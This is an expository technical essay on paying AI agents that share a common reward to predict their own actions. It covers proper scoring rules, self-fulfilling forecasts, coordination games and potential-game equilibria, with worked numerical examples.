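# Eliciting honest self-predictions from AI agents that share a reward

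## What is the principal asking the agents to do?

In economics, a *principal* is someone who gets work done through others and sets their pay. Those others can be AI agents, programs that choose actions to maximize their reward, which is a number the principal computes from what they did. A principal with several agents on one task may want to know beforehand what each will do, and the direct way to find out is to ask. Each agent states how likely it is to take each available action. It then acts, and the principal adds a small reward for the accuracy of its prediction.

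*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) develops a version of this for crowdsourcing. A requester asks a worker to predict her own behaviour for the next day, then pays her using a formula based on both her prediction and what she does. The paper considers one worker at a time and leaves to future work the harder case where workers' actions affect each other's payoffs, as they do for agents that share a reward.

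### The order of events

1. Each agent sends the principal a *self-prediction*, written q: a probability for each of its own possible actions, adding up to 1.
2. News may arrive. A tool breaks, say, or a file turns out to be missing.
3. The agents act, each choosing one action without seeing what the others choose.
4. The principal observes the actions and pays every agent.

The pay of agent i is

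U(everyone's actions) + α · S(qᵢ, aᵢ).

U is the *common reward*. It depends on what everyone did, and every agent receives all of it. The rest is the *per-agent term*, which goes to one agent alone. It is a score S for how well the agent's self-prediction qᵢ fitted its action aᵢ, multiplied by a *score weight* α that the principal sets. The model assumes that an agent wants the highest expected total and is indifferent to risk. Oka and colleagues assume the same of their worker.

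The news in step 2 is one reason to ask for probabilities rather than a plain announcement. In an example from Oka and colleagues, a worker has to photograph a certain place tomorrow. She plans to go in the daytime if it is sunny, go at night if it rains, and toss a coin if it is cloudy. The forecast gives a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, so her chance of going in the daytime is 0.7 plus half of 0.2, or 0.8. The correct answer today is therefore "80% daytime", even though she will know tomorrow when she is going.

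Let an agent's *action distribution* p be the probabilities with which it actually takes each action, assessed before the news comes in. A self-prediction q is *honest* when q = p. This definition ignores intentions, so an agent that misjudges itself is not honest in this sense, even if it has no wish to mislead anyone. The principal never observes p. It sees only one report and one action, and an agent that reports a 95% probability of A and then takes B may still have been honest.

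### What the reports are good for

An obvious use for the agents' predictions is planning. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) had in mind software companies, which can schedule resources and coordinate projects better with good forecasts of finishing times. They add that forecasts for parts of a task can inform other workers and help with re-planning along the way. Oka and colleagues mention electricity suppliers and operators of shuttle buses for big events, who must hold expensive reserves when they cannot tell what their customers will do. With AI agents, predictions might help the principal assign work. If one agent gives a 90% chance that it will spend the next hour repairing a database, the principal can assign another agent to the tests so that the two don't work in the same files.

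Reports also help a principal notice when an agent has departed from its plan. Suppose an agent reports A at 95% in each of ten similar, independent runs, then takes B in four of them. If the reports were honest, four or more Bs would occur in about one in a thousand such sets of ten runs, so the principal has good reason to find out what changed. Without the reports, the principal would have nothing to compare the four Bs with.

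### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* is a payment formula for forecasts. It takes the stated probabilities and the event that followed, and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *strictly proper* if a forecaster's expected score is highest when she states the probabilities she believes, and lower for every other statement. The quadratic score is the easiest example to work by hand:

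S(q, a) = 2q(a) − (the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in q).

Gneiting and Raftery subtract a further 1 from this, and Oka and colleagues add 1. The constant changes how much the forecaster earns but not which forecast earns the most.

Take an agent that will choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. If it reports exactly that, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. It scores 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 when it takes A and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 when it takes B, so on average it earns 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. The same sum for other reports gives:

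| Reported chance of A | Score if A | Score if B | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Exaggerating to 0.9 earns a little more when A happens but much less when B happens, so the average drops by 0.08. This drop is the squared distance between the report and the truth, (0.9 − 0.7)² + (0.1 − 0.3)², and Gneiting and Raftery give the same formula for any number of possible events. Understating by the same amount lowers the average equally.

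Some sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration. For example, a principal might set an agent's reward equal to the probability it had put on the action it took. The honest report of 0.7 then earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, a report of 0.9 earns 0.66, and a report of 1 earns 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery warn against this *linear score*, which encourages forecasters to overstate whatever they think most likely.

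The table holds the agent's behaviour at 0.7 and varies only the report. That is reasonable for a weather forecaster, who cannot change the weather, but an agent forecasting itself can also raise its score by changing what it does. Bacon and colleagues describe how this can cause trouble when a manager forecasts the finishing time of a worker's job. Under one simple pair of scoring formulas, the manager can announce a later time and the worker can slow down to match it exactly, and together they score higher. Oka and colleagues prove that a strictly proper rule makes the forecast and behaviour of a single, fully optimising agent match, though sometimes the agent achieves this by changing its behaviour rather than its forecast.

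### A game with a good outcome and a worse one

A small game shows what having several agents adds to the problem. Two agents each choose A or B, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 takes B** | 0 | 6 |

A and B might be two file formats for a joint project. The project works if both agents use the same format, and works better if that format is A, but it does not run if they use different formats.

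The usual notion of a stable outcome is the *Nash equilibrium*, introduced in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may be *mixed*, meaning the player chooses its action at random with fixed probabilities. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

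If we set aside the per-agent terms for now, this game has three equilibria. Both agents taking A is an equilibrium, and so is both taking B, because an agent that switches alone falls to 0 from 10 or 6 respectively. The third is mixed. If the partner takes A with probability x, choosing A earns 10x on average and choosing B earns 6(1 − x). An agent is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at x = 3/8. So each agent takes A with probability 3/8 and expects 10 × 3/8 = 3.75, which is less than it would get if both agreed on either format. The agents mismatch 15 times in 32 on average. There are no other equilibria, because at any other x one action is strictly better, and an agent whose partner always takes the same action does best by always matching it.

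In the mixed equilibrium, each agent takes the better action, A, less often than the worse one. Its probability of taking A, 3/8, has to leave its partner indifferent between the two actions. Since matching on A gives a higher reward, a smaller chance of a match is enough to make A as attractive as the other action.

Nash noted that a game's equilibria can differ in value to the players, and here they are worth 10, 6 and 3.75. All of them meet the definition of an equilibrium, not only those worth 10. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013), which deals with cooperative agents, states that Nash equilibria "do not solve the coordination problem". Agents may easily identify the best joint actions and still not know which of them to adopt.

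The 10/6 game hardly seems to pose that problem for agents that reason their way to a choice from scratch. Only one outcome is best, and A is the better choice for any agent that gives its partner more than a 3/8 chance of taking A. That includes an agent with no idea what its partner will do, which would put the chance at one half. Agents that learn by trial can still end up on B. This happens if both start out taking A less than 3/8 of the time and each shifts toward whichever action currently earns more reward. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (2023) reports a similar result in a common-reward game with three actions, two good equilibria and one inferior one. As the penalty for mismatches grew, learners that did not anticipate each other's learning ended up at the inferior equilibrium.

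The threshold can also be much higher than 3/8. In a two-agent game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each agent either makes a query or works from what it has locally. Each agent gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both stay local, but querying is the better choice only for an agent that thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to query too. Payoffs in this game are private, whereas the agents in the 10/6 game share a common payoff. People can often coordinate without talking by choosing the option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests more than 20 language models on tasks of this sort and compares their choices with those of humans.

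Putting the per-agent terms back can change which equilibria exist. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example with a private bonus that has nothing to do with forecasting. Two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their part of a service, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the weaker one, or 2 if the parts tie. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. A principal therefore cannot assume that a private reward is harmless just because most of the total reward is shared.

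### Honest reports, reports that agree, and a good result

A principal that wants "accurate predictions from the team" could mean several things. It could want each agent's report to be honest (q = p), which depends only on that agent's report and its own behaviour. It could want the reports to agree, so that agent 1's prediction about agent 2 matches what agent 2 reports about itself, and vice versa. Or it could want a high U and assume that accurate predictions would produce it.

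Honesty does not secure agreement. Suppose agent 1 expects its partner to take A, reports A with certainty and takes A, while agent 2 expects B, reports B with certainty and takes B. Both self-predictions came true, and both agents collect the full quadratic score of 1. The common reward is 0. Each agent was right about itself and wrong about the other. (When a shared signal ties the agents' choices together, the relevant notion is the *correlated equilibrium*, a relative of Nash's.)

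Agents can be honest and agree with each other and still get a poor result. Suppose both agents expect B, report B with certainty and take B. Every report is honest and each agent is right about its partner, but the common reward is 6 when it could have been 10. The accuracy score doesn't close that gap, because a certain and correct forecast scores 1 whether it is of A or B. With α = 1, each agent gets 7 on B and would get 11 on A. An agent that has reported B and then tries A alone gets 0 from the common reward and −1 from the accuracy score.

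Agents can get a good result without reporting honestly. If two agents both report B with certainty and both take A, they earn the common reward of 10, minus the α that each loses on its score, but the principal has a useless plan.

Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that people who build AI systems, unlike economists who only want to predict what players will do, have to get the agents to play the same good equilibrium. Otherwise each agent may play its part in a different equilibrium, and the combination may be neither stable nor good. A scoring rule for self-predictions was not designed to coordinate agents in this way.

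### Who sees the reports

In the simplest version of the model, the reports are sealed. Only the principal reads them, and it does nothing with them until the agents have acted. Agent 2 therefore cannot respond to agent 1's report. The report can influence only agent 1's own choice, because that choice now affects agent 1's score.

Sealing the reports is hard because the principal wanted them in order to act on them. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee, where estimates of how likely each candidate is to accept affect who gets an offer and in what order. A committee member with a favourite has a reason to bias the estimate even if no candidate sees it. Oka and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the worker's utility does not depend on what the requester does. That assumption is reasonable for a bus company deciding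 how many buses to keep in reserve, but much less so for a principal that reads agent 1's forecast and reassigns agent 2, because agent 1's reward depends partly on agent 2's work.

If the other agents can also read the reports, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this by letting a stated probability p̂ move the true probability to φ(p̂), and shows that strictly proper rules can then reward a forecaster for manipulating the world. In the 10/6 game, this influence could help. If agent 1 reports "A, with certainty" and agent 2 believes it, agent 2's best reply is A, which makes A the best choice for agent 1 as well. But a report of "B, with certainty" would lead both agents to choose B in the same way, and each would receive 4 less.

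## When does paying an agent to predict its own action make the prediction true?

Early work on scoring rules dealt with forecasters who could not influence the event. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of what makes a rule proper. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy assumed neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. An agent that forecasts its own action violates this assumption completely. Oka and colleagues prove that strictly proper rules still work for a single agent, and that no other rule works for every agent.

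Here, "work" means that the agent's best report is *self-fulfilling*. Such a report is based on a plan that says what the agent will do for each piece of news that might arrive. The report must equal the action distribution that the plan produces, and the agent must still want to follow the plan after the news arrives, given what it has reported and what it now stands to earn. The report is then a *fixed point*, a prediction that is still accurate after the agent has reacted to it.

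### The proof

The worker in the model receives a *gross utility*, which depends on her action and the news, plus the accuracy payment. For the agents in the principal's team, the common reward takes the place of gross utility.

Suppose the payment is strictly proper and the worker has found the plan and report that together give her the highest expected total. If she changed only the report, her gross utility and the probabilities of her actions would stay the same, so she earns the most in expectation by reporting those probabilities honestly. She also has no reason to depart from the plan when it is time to act. If another action would give her a higher total on rainy days, given the same report, then a plan with that action on rainy days would have had a higher expected total from the start, and she would have chosen it instead.

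For the converse, suppose the payment is not strictly proper. Then for some action distribution p, an agent who acts according to p earns at least as much from some false report as from the honest one. Oka and colleagues construct a worker in this position. Each action has its own kind of news, which she receives with the probability that p assigns to that action, and the matching action is worth far more to her than any accuracy payment. (They assume that payments are never negative and have a maximum.) She always takes the matching action, whatever she reported, so her action distribution is p, and she loses nothing by making the false report and may earn more.

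This converse shows that an improper rule fails for some agent, but the rule may still work for others. For example, the linear score encourages agents to exaggerate their probabilities, but an agent that always takes A reports correctly because its probability of taking A is already 1.

The result also depends on what the worker is like:

- She is indifferent to risk. A cautious worker might prefer to report 50/50, since the quadratic score then pays the same whichever action she takes.
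- Her beliefs about outside events are correct. If she plans to work at night only when it rains, and thinks rain has a 10% chance when the chance is really 30%, she will report 10% for night work and do it 30% of the time. She will have kept to her plan, but the principal will have a wrong forecast.
- She can find the best combination of plan and report, which becomes laborious when there are many actions and many kinds of news.

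### The weather example

Oka and colleagues give their photographer a gross utility that depends on the weather and on when she goes.

| | Sunny (70%) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Daytime** | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| **Night** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

She has no preference on cloudy days, so without an accuracy payment, her plan to toss a coin on those days is as good as any. The plan gives an 80% chance of daytime overall, and its expected gross utility is 7 + 1 + 0.8 = 8.8.

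Oka and colleagues reward her with the *spherical score*, which divides the probability she gave to her action by the square root of the sum of all her squared probabilities, and multiplies the result by α. With α = 5, a report of 80/20 earns her 4.85 if she goes by day and 1.21 if she goes at night. The report is honest as long as she tosses the coin. But on a cloudy day she gets 5 + 4.85 = 9.85 by day and 5 + 1.21 = 6.21 at night, so she no longer wants to toss it, and the 80/20 report is not self-fulfilling.

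If she decides to go by day under cloud as well, she will go by day 90% of the time and at night 10% of the time. If she reports this distribution, she is paid 4.97 when she goes by day and 0.55 when she goes at night. In rain she still prefers the night, when her total is 8.55, compared with 4.97 by day. Her expected total is 13.33, of which 8.8 is gross utility, so the accuracy payment has settled her choice on cloudy days without reducing her gross utility.

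With α = 10, her best option is to report "daytime" with certainty and work by day whatever the weather. This gives her 8 + 10 = 18, while continuing to work at night in the rain would give 8.8 + 9.06 = 17.86. When it rains, she now photographs by day, for a gross utility of 0, because her report has made doing so worth 10 to her.

The change happens between these two weights. An honest 90/10 report earns α times the square root of 0.82 on average, or about 0.906α, and a certain one earns α. The two plans are equally good when

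8.8 + 0.906α = 8 + α,

which gives α ≈ 8.5. Above that weight, her expected gross utility falls from 8.8 to 8.0.

Oka and colleagues give the loss in this example as 8. That is her loss on a rainy day, when she gets 0 instead of the 8 she could have had from working at night. Since it rains one day in ten, she loses 0.8 on average. They also note that the loss never exceeds the largest possible payment. On any given day, she will give up no more gross utility than she gains in score by choosing one action over the other, and under the spherical score this gain is at most α.

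### Why certainty earns more

The worker became more predictable because honest forecasts score higher when behaviour is easier to predict. Under the quadratic score, an agent that honestly forecasts how often it takes A scores 0.50 on average if it takes A half the time, 0.82 if it takes A 90% of the time, and 1 if it always takes A.

No strictly proper rule avoids this. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the action distribution is p. Gneiting and Raftery prove, under a mild technical condition, that a rule is strictly proper if and only if G is *strictly convex*, meaning its graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points. Waghmare and Ziegel briefly explain why G has this shape for a strictly proper rule, using penalties where this text uses rewards. Suppose an agent follows one plan on half of all days and a different plan on the other half. With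 a separate report for each kind of day, it would earn the average of the two honest scores. If it has to make a single report for all days, its best choice is the average of the two distributions, but that report is wrong for each kind of day, so the agent scores less on both.

Oka and colleagues prove that at least one optimal plan fixes a single action for each piece of news, so an agent never gains by choosing at random. Under such a plan, any uncertainty in the best report comes from not knowing what the news will be. An agent that expects no news will predict a single action with 100% probability and take it. If several agents are rewarded this way, each has the same motive to become predictable.

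Swapping one strictly proper rule for another cannot remove the motive, so any remedy must change another part of the design. The principal can keep α small, so that the agent gives up little on the task to improve its score.

### Quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scores

The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the action it took. The table compares it with the quadratic and spherical scores. All columns use α = 1 except the last, which gives the weight at which the photographer stops working at night in the rain.

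| | Honest 50/50 | Honest 90/10 | Honest and certain | Lowest possible score | Weight at which night work ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic** | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1 | −1 | 4.4 |
| **Spherical** | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| **Logarithmic** | −0.69 | −0.33 | 0 | no limit | 2.5 |

The weights in the last column are not directly comparable, because the scores have different scales. An erratum to *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009), a paper on forecasters who can affect the outcome, defines a measure that can be used to compare them. A rule provides incentive c if, for every fixed report an agent might give without thinking, there are circumstances in which the truth would have earned at least c more. With two actions, the safest thoughtless report is 50/50, and the incentive per unit of weight is 0.50 for the quadratic score,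 0.29 for the spherical and 0.69 for the logarithmic. By this measure, the photographer gives up night work when the incentive reaches 2.2 under the quadratic score, 2.5 under the spherical and 1.7 under the logarithmic. The spherical score still distorts her behaviour least and the logarithmic most, but the differences are much smaller than the raw weights suggest.

The logarithmic score has a more serious drawback. If an agent gives an action zero probability and then takes it, the score is minus infinity. An agent might report no chance of stopping to ask for help, then discover that its planned command would delete the wrong files. For any positive α, running the command would give it a higher reward than stopping. A principal could limit the penalty to 4.6α by forbidding reports below 1%, but an agent with a smaller chance of taking some action could then no longer report it honestly.

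An advantage of the logarithmic score is that it depends only on the probability the agent gave to the action it took. The quadratic score also depends on how the agent spread the remaining probability. If there are three actions and the agent takes A, a report of 60/20/20 scores 0.76 and a report of 60/40/0 scores 0.68. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) cites a comparison by Bickel (2007) that favours the logarithmic score when forecasters are not indifferent to risk and when the aim is to rank them. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two strictly proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

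For agents that choose the action they forecast, limiting the penalty seems to matter more than these advantages. The quadratic score limits it, and the score's effect on behaviour is easy to calculate. Once an agent has reported its prediction, taking A instead of B earns it 2α times the difference between the probabilities it stated for A and B.

### Finding the best report

An agent that wants the best plan can compare all those that fix one action for each piece of news. The photographer has only eight. With eight actions and eight kinds of news there are 8⁸, or nearly 17 million. Oka and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut:

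1. Start from any report.
2. For each piece of news, find the action with the highest total, given that report.
3. Work out the action distribution that results. If it equals the report, stop. Otherwise make it the new report and go back to step 2.

With α = 5, the photographer can start from 80/20, find that she should go by day under cloud, change her report to 90/10 and stop there. The procedure always ends, because every change of report raises her expected total and there are only finitely many plans, and the report it ends on is self-fulfilling.

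But it may not be the best report. With α = 9, the photographer again goes from 80/20 to 90/10 and stops, with an expected total of 16.95. She would have got 17 by reporting "daytime" with certainty. Either report comes true if she makes it. For any α between 8 and about 9.05, whether she works at night in the rain can depend on the report she starts from. A principal that sees an accurate report therefore cannot conclude that the agent found its best plan.

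Oka and colleagues tested the shortcut with simulated agents on random problems with 4 to 8 actions and as many kinds of news as actions, using 100 problems of each size. They drew gross utilities between 0 and 100 and used the spherical score with weights of 25, 50 and 100. The shortcut reached more than 92% of the best possible total of gross utility and score in about two rounds on average. It did somewhat worse at larger weights, probably because the best report was then further from the starting point, which ignored the accuracy payment. Because the total combines gross utility and score, we can't tell from the 92% how much gross utility the agents gave up.

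In another simulation, Oka and colleagues exposed the agent to an unforeseen event. The agent had eight actions and had planned for four kinds of news, but then received a fifth kind, which gave every action a new random value. They counted the result as acceptable to the principal if the agent chose an action to which it had given some probability, since the principal had prepared for those. Acceptable results became more common as α rose, but the agents also gave up better actions to stay within their forecasts. That suits a bus company that has already hired its drivers, but it is less welcome when the unforeseen event is a good reason to change the plan.

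### When the forecaster and the actor are different

The proof assumed that one agent chooses both the report and the action to maximize the same total reward. The result can fail if a principal instead builds a separate program to predict what the agent will do.

Suppose an agent can take A, which is worth 7, or B, whose value it learns just before acting and which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Without a reward for accuracy, it takes A whenever B is worth less than 7, which is 70% of the time. If the quadratic score with α = 1 is added to its reward, its best report gives A a probability of 5/6, or about 83%. After that report, the agent scores 4/3 more for taking A than for taking B, so it takes A whenever B is worth less than 8⅓, which is 5/6 of the time and matches its report.

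Suppose a separate program makes the report and earns only the accuracy score, while the agent still chooses actions based on the full total. The program does best by reporting 100%. The agent then takes A 90% of the time, which gives the program an expected score of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the true report of 83%. A single agent doing both jobs would not make this false report, because it would gain 0.08 in score but lose 0.11 in gross utility. The program makes it because its reward doesn't include that loss.

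Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that when forecasts can influence outcomes, ordinary proper scoring rules do not reliably elicit correct forecasts. One of their solutions, for forecasts that inform a decision, rewards the forecaster with the decision-maker's utility plus a suitably scaled strictly proper score. The agents' reward in the principal's scheme, U + α · S, has the same form. In the example above, giving the program a full share of the agent's gross utility would bring its best report back to 83%.

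Bacon and colleagues study a case in which the forecaster is a manager and the actor is a worker. The worker shares what she knows before the manager makes the forecast, then decides how hard to work. She can deliberately work more slowly, but she cannot finish faster than her best effort allows. The manager forecasts only the expected completion time. The company wants the worker to share her information and do her best, and the manager to report the true expected time. It also wants the two to be unable to gain by colluding.

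Bacon and colleagues work out exactly which payments achieve all four. Both people must receive a proper score for the expected time, so that the worker too gains from an accurate forecast. The worker's score, and the sum of the two scores, must never rise when the job takes longer. For a job of at most ten hours, one such payment to each of them is

−21 × (actual time) + 2 × (actual time) × (forecast) − (forecast)².

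A six-hour job with a correct forecast scores −90. If the manager forecasts seven hours, the score is −98 if the worker slows down to match and −91 if the worker still finishes in six. Neither padding the forecast nor working slowly improves the score. Because all these scores are negative, a worker might prefer one long job to several short ones. To prevent this, Bacon and colleagues add a fixed bonus for each completed job.

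The term that charges for actual time stops the worker from dawdling. An amount that depends only on the outcome would make no difference to a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, but this worker controls how long the job takes and responds to the charge. The company can use such a term because it knows that faster is better. Oka and colleagues' requester has no preference between day and night and only wants to know which it will be.

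The problem came from a scheme that IBM had run since 2009. For each task, a "Blue Sheet" recorded the manager's forecast of the effort required and the actual completion time, and the company recognised the top scorers. The scoring system had none of the four properties. Bacon and colleagues found some signs that workers and managers were colluding, but much of the data was self-reported, and they do not draw strong conclusions from it.

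They leave open what to do when a forecaster may revise the forecast during the work. If the company averages the scores of all the forecasts, the pair can send many just before the job ends, when they can hardly be wrong. If the company instead weights each forecast by how long it stood, the worker may linger over the parts that are easiest to forecast. A principal that asks its agents for updates while they work would face the same problem.

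Shi and colleagues look at the principal's interests more broadly. They worry about *prediction markets*, in which people trade on whether something will happen. A market on whether a product will be released successfully could reward an employee for sabotaging the release. Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no reason to take actions that harm the principal, and they describe all the proper scoring rules with this property. Bacon and colleagues say that their own result can be derived from a generalised version of this work. In the worst case, an aligned scheme with n forecasters can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one that is not aligned. Shi and colleagues' forecasters care only about these payments, whereas Oka and colleagues' worker could also lose her gross utility.

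Such outside stakes can keep behaviour unchanged. Di and colleagues model two employees who work on a project and also trade in a market on whether it will succeed, with payments based on the quadratic score. If hard work has a net cost or net benefit to the employees, within a certain range, they work as they would without the market and report truthfully. If they are indifferent between working hard and slacking, the market can change how hard they work and lead them to misreport. The photographer behaved similarly at α = 5, when the payment determined what she did on cloudy days but didn't change what she did on rainy nights.

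## What happens to the shared task when every agent is paid this way?

Oka and colleagues proved their result for a single worker whose environment does not react to her. On a team, an agent's best plan depends on its partners' plans. But because the reports are sealed, agent 1 can treat its partner's plan as a fixed part of its environment. The single-agent result then applies whatever plan the partner follows, so every report in a Nash equilibrium is honest. This result doesn't determine which equilibria the team has, which one it reaches, or how much common reward it earns there.

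### One function that tracks every agent's pay

Suppose agent 1 changes its report, its plan or both, while everyone else carries on as before. Its pay changes because U changes and because its own score changes. Agent 2's score stays the same, since it depends only on agent 2's report and agent 2's action. Now consider the sum

Φ = U + α · [S(q₁, a₁) + S(q₂, a₂) + … + S(qₙ, aₙ)],

where U and the scores are averages over the news and over any coin tosses. When agent 1 alone makes a change, Φ rises or falls by exactly as much as agent 1's pay, because the other scores in the sum have not moved. The same holds for each of the other agents.

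A game with such a function is an *exact potential game*, a class that Monderer and Shapley introduced in 1996, and the function is its *potential*. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives a test for whether a game has a potential. The test splits the game into component games, each with its own set of "active" players, whose choices affect the payoffs in that component. The game has a potential exactly when all the active players in each component have identical payoffs, and the potential is the sum of those shared payoffs. The principal's scheme passes because everyone receives the same U and each score has only one active player. It would still pass if the principal gave each agent a different score weight.

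No agent is paid Φ. Φ also differs from the team's total pay, which includes U once per agent, while Φ includes it only once. This difference matters when news can arrive.

Any combination of reports and plans that maximises Φ is an equilibrium, because an agent that could gain by changing its own report or plan would also raise Φ. Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, notes that potential games with finitely many strategies always have an equilibrium without randomising, and studies what remains true when some players have infinitely many. The agents here have infinitely many possible reports but, as in the single-agent case, none gains from reporting dishonestly or from randomising after its report. That leaves only honest reports with plans that fix one action for each piece of news. There are finitely many such plans, so at least one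 equilibrium has this form.

The potential also helps agents learn an equilibrium. If agents revise their plans one at a time, and each moves only to a plan that gives it a higher reward, Φ rises with every move. Because there are finitely many plans, Φ cannot rise forever, so the agents eventually stop at an equilibrium.

The agents have to take turns. Suppose that in the 10/6 game agent 1 is on A and agent 2 is on B, and in each round both respond simultaneously to the other's last choice. They swap formats and mismatch again every round. Each can report its next choice with certainty and get a perfect accuracy score, while the common reward stays at 0.

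Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, point out that taking turns requires someone to schedule the updates. In their method all agents update at once, but each moves only part of the way from its current probabilities towards its best response. Each agent's reward also includes a bonus proportional to the *entropy* of its behaviour, a measure of how unpredictable that behaviour is. By the same argument as for the scores above, this adds the sum of the agents' bonuses to the potential.

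An honest agent's expected logarithmic score is the negative of its entropy, so a principal that rewards accuracy penalises entropy, whereas Cen and colleagues reward it. They prove that learning converges when entropy is rewarded, and when all agents share one payoff, their bound on the number of steps does not grow with the number of agents. The proof does not cover an entropy penalty, but the argument about taking turns works in both cases.

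### Certain reports in the 10/6 game

Without news, all agents using format A and all agents using format B both remain equilibria at any score weight α. This is because each agent earns 10 + α on A or 6 + α on B, while an agent that switches format alone earns at most α.

In the third equilibrium, each agent takes A with probability 3/8. An agent that reports this probability honestly and then randomizes has an expected score of (3/8)² + (5/8)², or about 0.53. Against a partner that also takes A with probability 3/8, both actions yield an expected common reward of 3.75. Randomizing is therefore no longer optimal, because the agent can gain about 0.47α by choosing either action and reporting it with certainty.

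Each agent can randomize before reporting without losing any reward. It picks A with probability 3/8, reports its pick with certainty and carries it out. It then earns 3.75 + α, and since A and B still bring in equal common reward, neither agent has a reason to change. All the reports are honest, given what each agent knows when it makes them. The two agents still mismatch as often as they did without the payment. When they do, the principal has one certain report of A and one of B, so it can foresee the mismatch, but if it intervened, the reports would no longer be sealed.

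So the accuracy payment leaves all three outcomes of this game in place and adds α to each agent's pay in all of them.

### When the plan should change with the news

News gives the agents a reason to be unpredictable. Suppose that on one day in ten, after reporting, both agents learn that format A is broken. On those days two As pay 0, two Bs pay 8, and a mismatch still pays 0. On the other days the payoffs are 10 and 6 as before. Three plans can be equilibria when both agents follow them:

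| Plan that both follow | Common reward U | Honest report (A/B) | Each agent's pay | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switch on the news** | 9.8 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 9.8 + 0.82α | 9.8 + 1.64α |
| **Always A** | 9 | 1 / 0 | 9 + α | 9 + 2α |
| **Always B** | 6.2 | 0 / 1 | 6.2 + α | 6.2 + 2α |

(The remaining plan, B on ordinary days and A on the news, is never an equilibrium when α is positive, because either agent would do better by always taking B.)

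The principal would like the agents to switch. Consider an agent whose partner does so. If it always takes A instead, it matches on ordinary days and mismatches on news days, for a common reward of 9. It loses 0.8 of U and gains 0.18α in score. It will abandon switching when

0.18α > 0.8, or α > 4.44.

An agent that has already reported 0.9/0.1 keeps choosing B on news days up to a higher value of α. On those days its reward is 8 − 0.62α for B and 0.98α for A, so A is better only when α exceeds 5. When α is between 4.44 and 5, the agent would follow the switching plan if it had reported it, but it gets a higher reward by reporting A with certainty instead.

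"Always A", on the other hand, is an equilibrium at every positive α. If the partner will take A on a news day, the common reward is 0 whatever the agent does, and planning to switch would lower the agent's score by 0.18α. When α = 0, each agent could try B on news days without losing anything, and sooner or later both might try it on the same day and discover the reward of 8. When α is positive, an agent that has reported A with certainty loses 2α each time it tries B, so the score holds the agents at an outcome they could otherwise have drifted away from.

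This makes the damage hard to undo. If a principal sets α at 6 and both agents settle on "always A", they will stay there even after the principal cuts α to 1. Each earns 10, while an agent that plans to switch alone would earn 9.82. They will leave "always A" only if both change together or explore enough to find the better plan. It seems safer to train the agents on the common reward first and add the accuracy payment once they have learned to switch.

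### The second threshold

Below 4.44, both "switch" and "always A" are equilibria, and something other than the definition of equilibrium has to decide between them. The potential already favours "always A" when

9 + 2α > 9.8 + 1.64α, or α > 2.22.

When α = 3, each agent earns 12.26 if both switch and 12 if both always take A, so both agents and the principal prefer switching. But the potential is higher for always taking A (15) than for switching (14.72), because it counts the extra 0.8 of common reward once and the lost 0.18 of score twice, once for each agent.

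The potential matters when agents learn by trial and sometimes err. At α = 3, an agent that abandons the switching equilibrium by itself loses 0.26, while one that abandons "always A" by itself loses 0.54. The first mistake loses less, so learners make it more often, and when one does, its partner does best to follow.

The same effect appears in how sure an agent must be that its partner will switch. If the partner will switch with probability y, an agent that switches gains 0.8y in common reward and loses 0.18α in score. At α = 3, it should switch only if it is more than 67.5% sure that its partner will. In a symmetric game with two agents and two choices, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better one for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to do either. "Always A" is risk-dominant when α is above 2.22. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*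 (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with the higher payoff.

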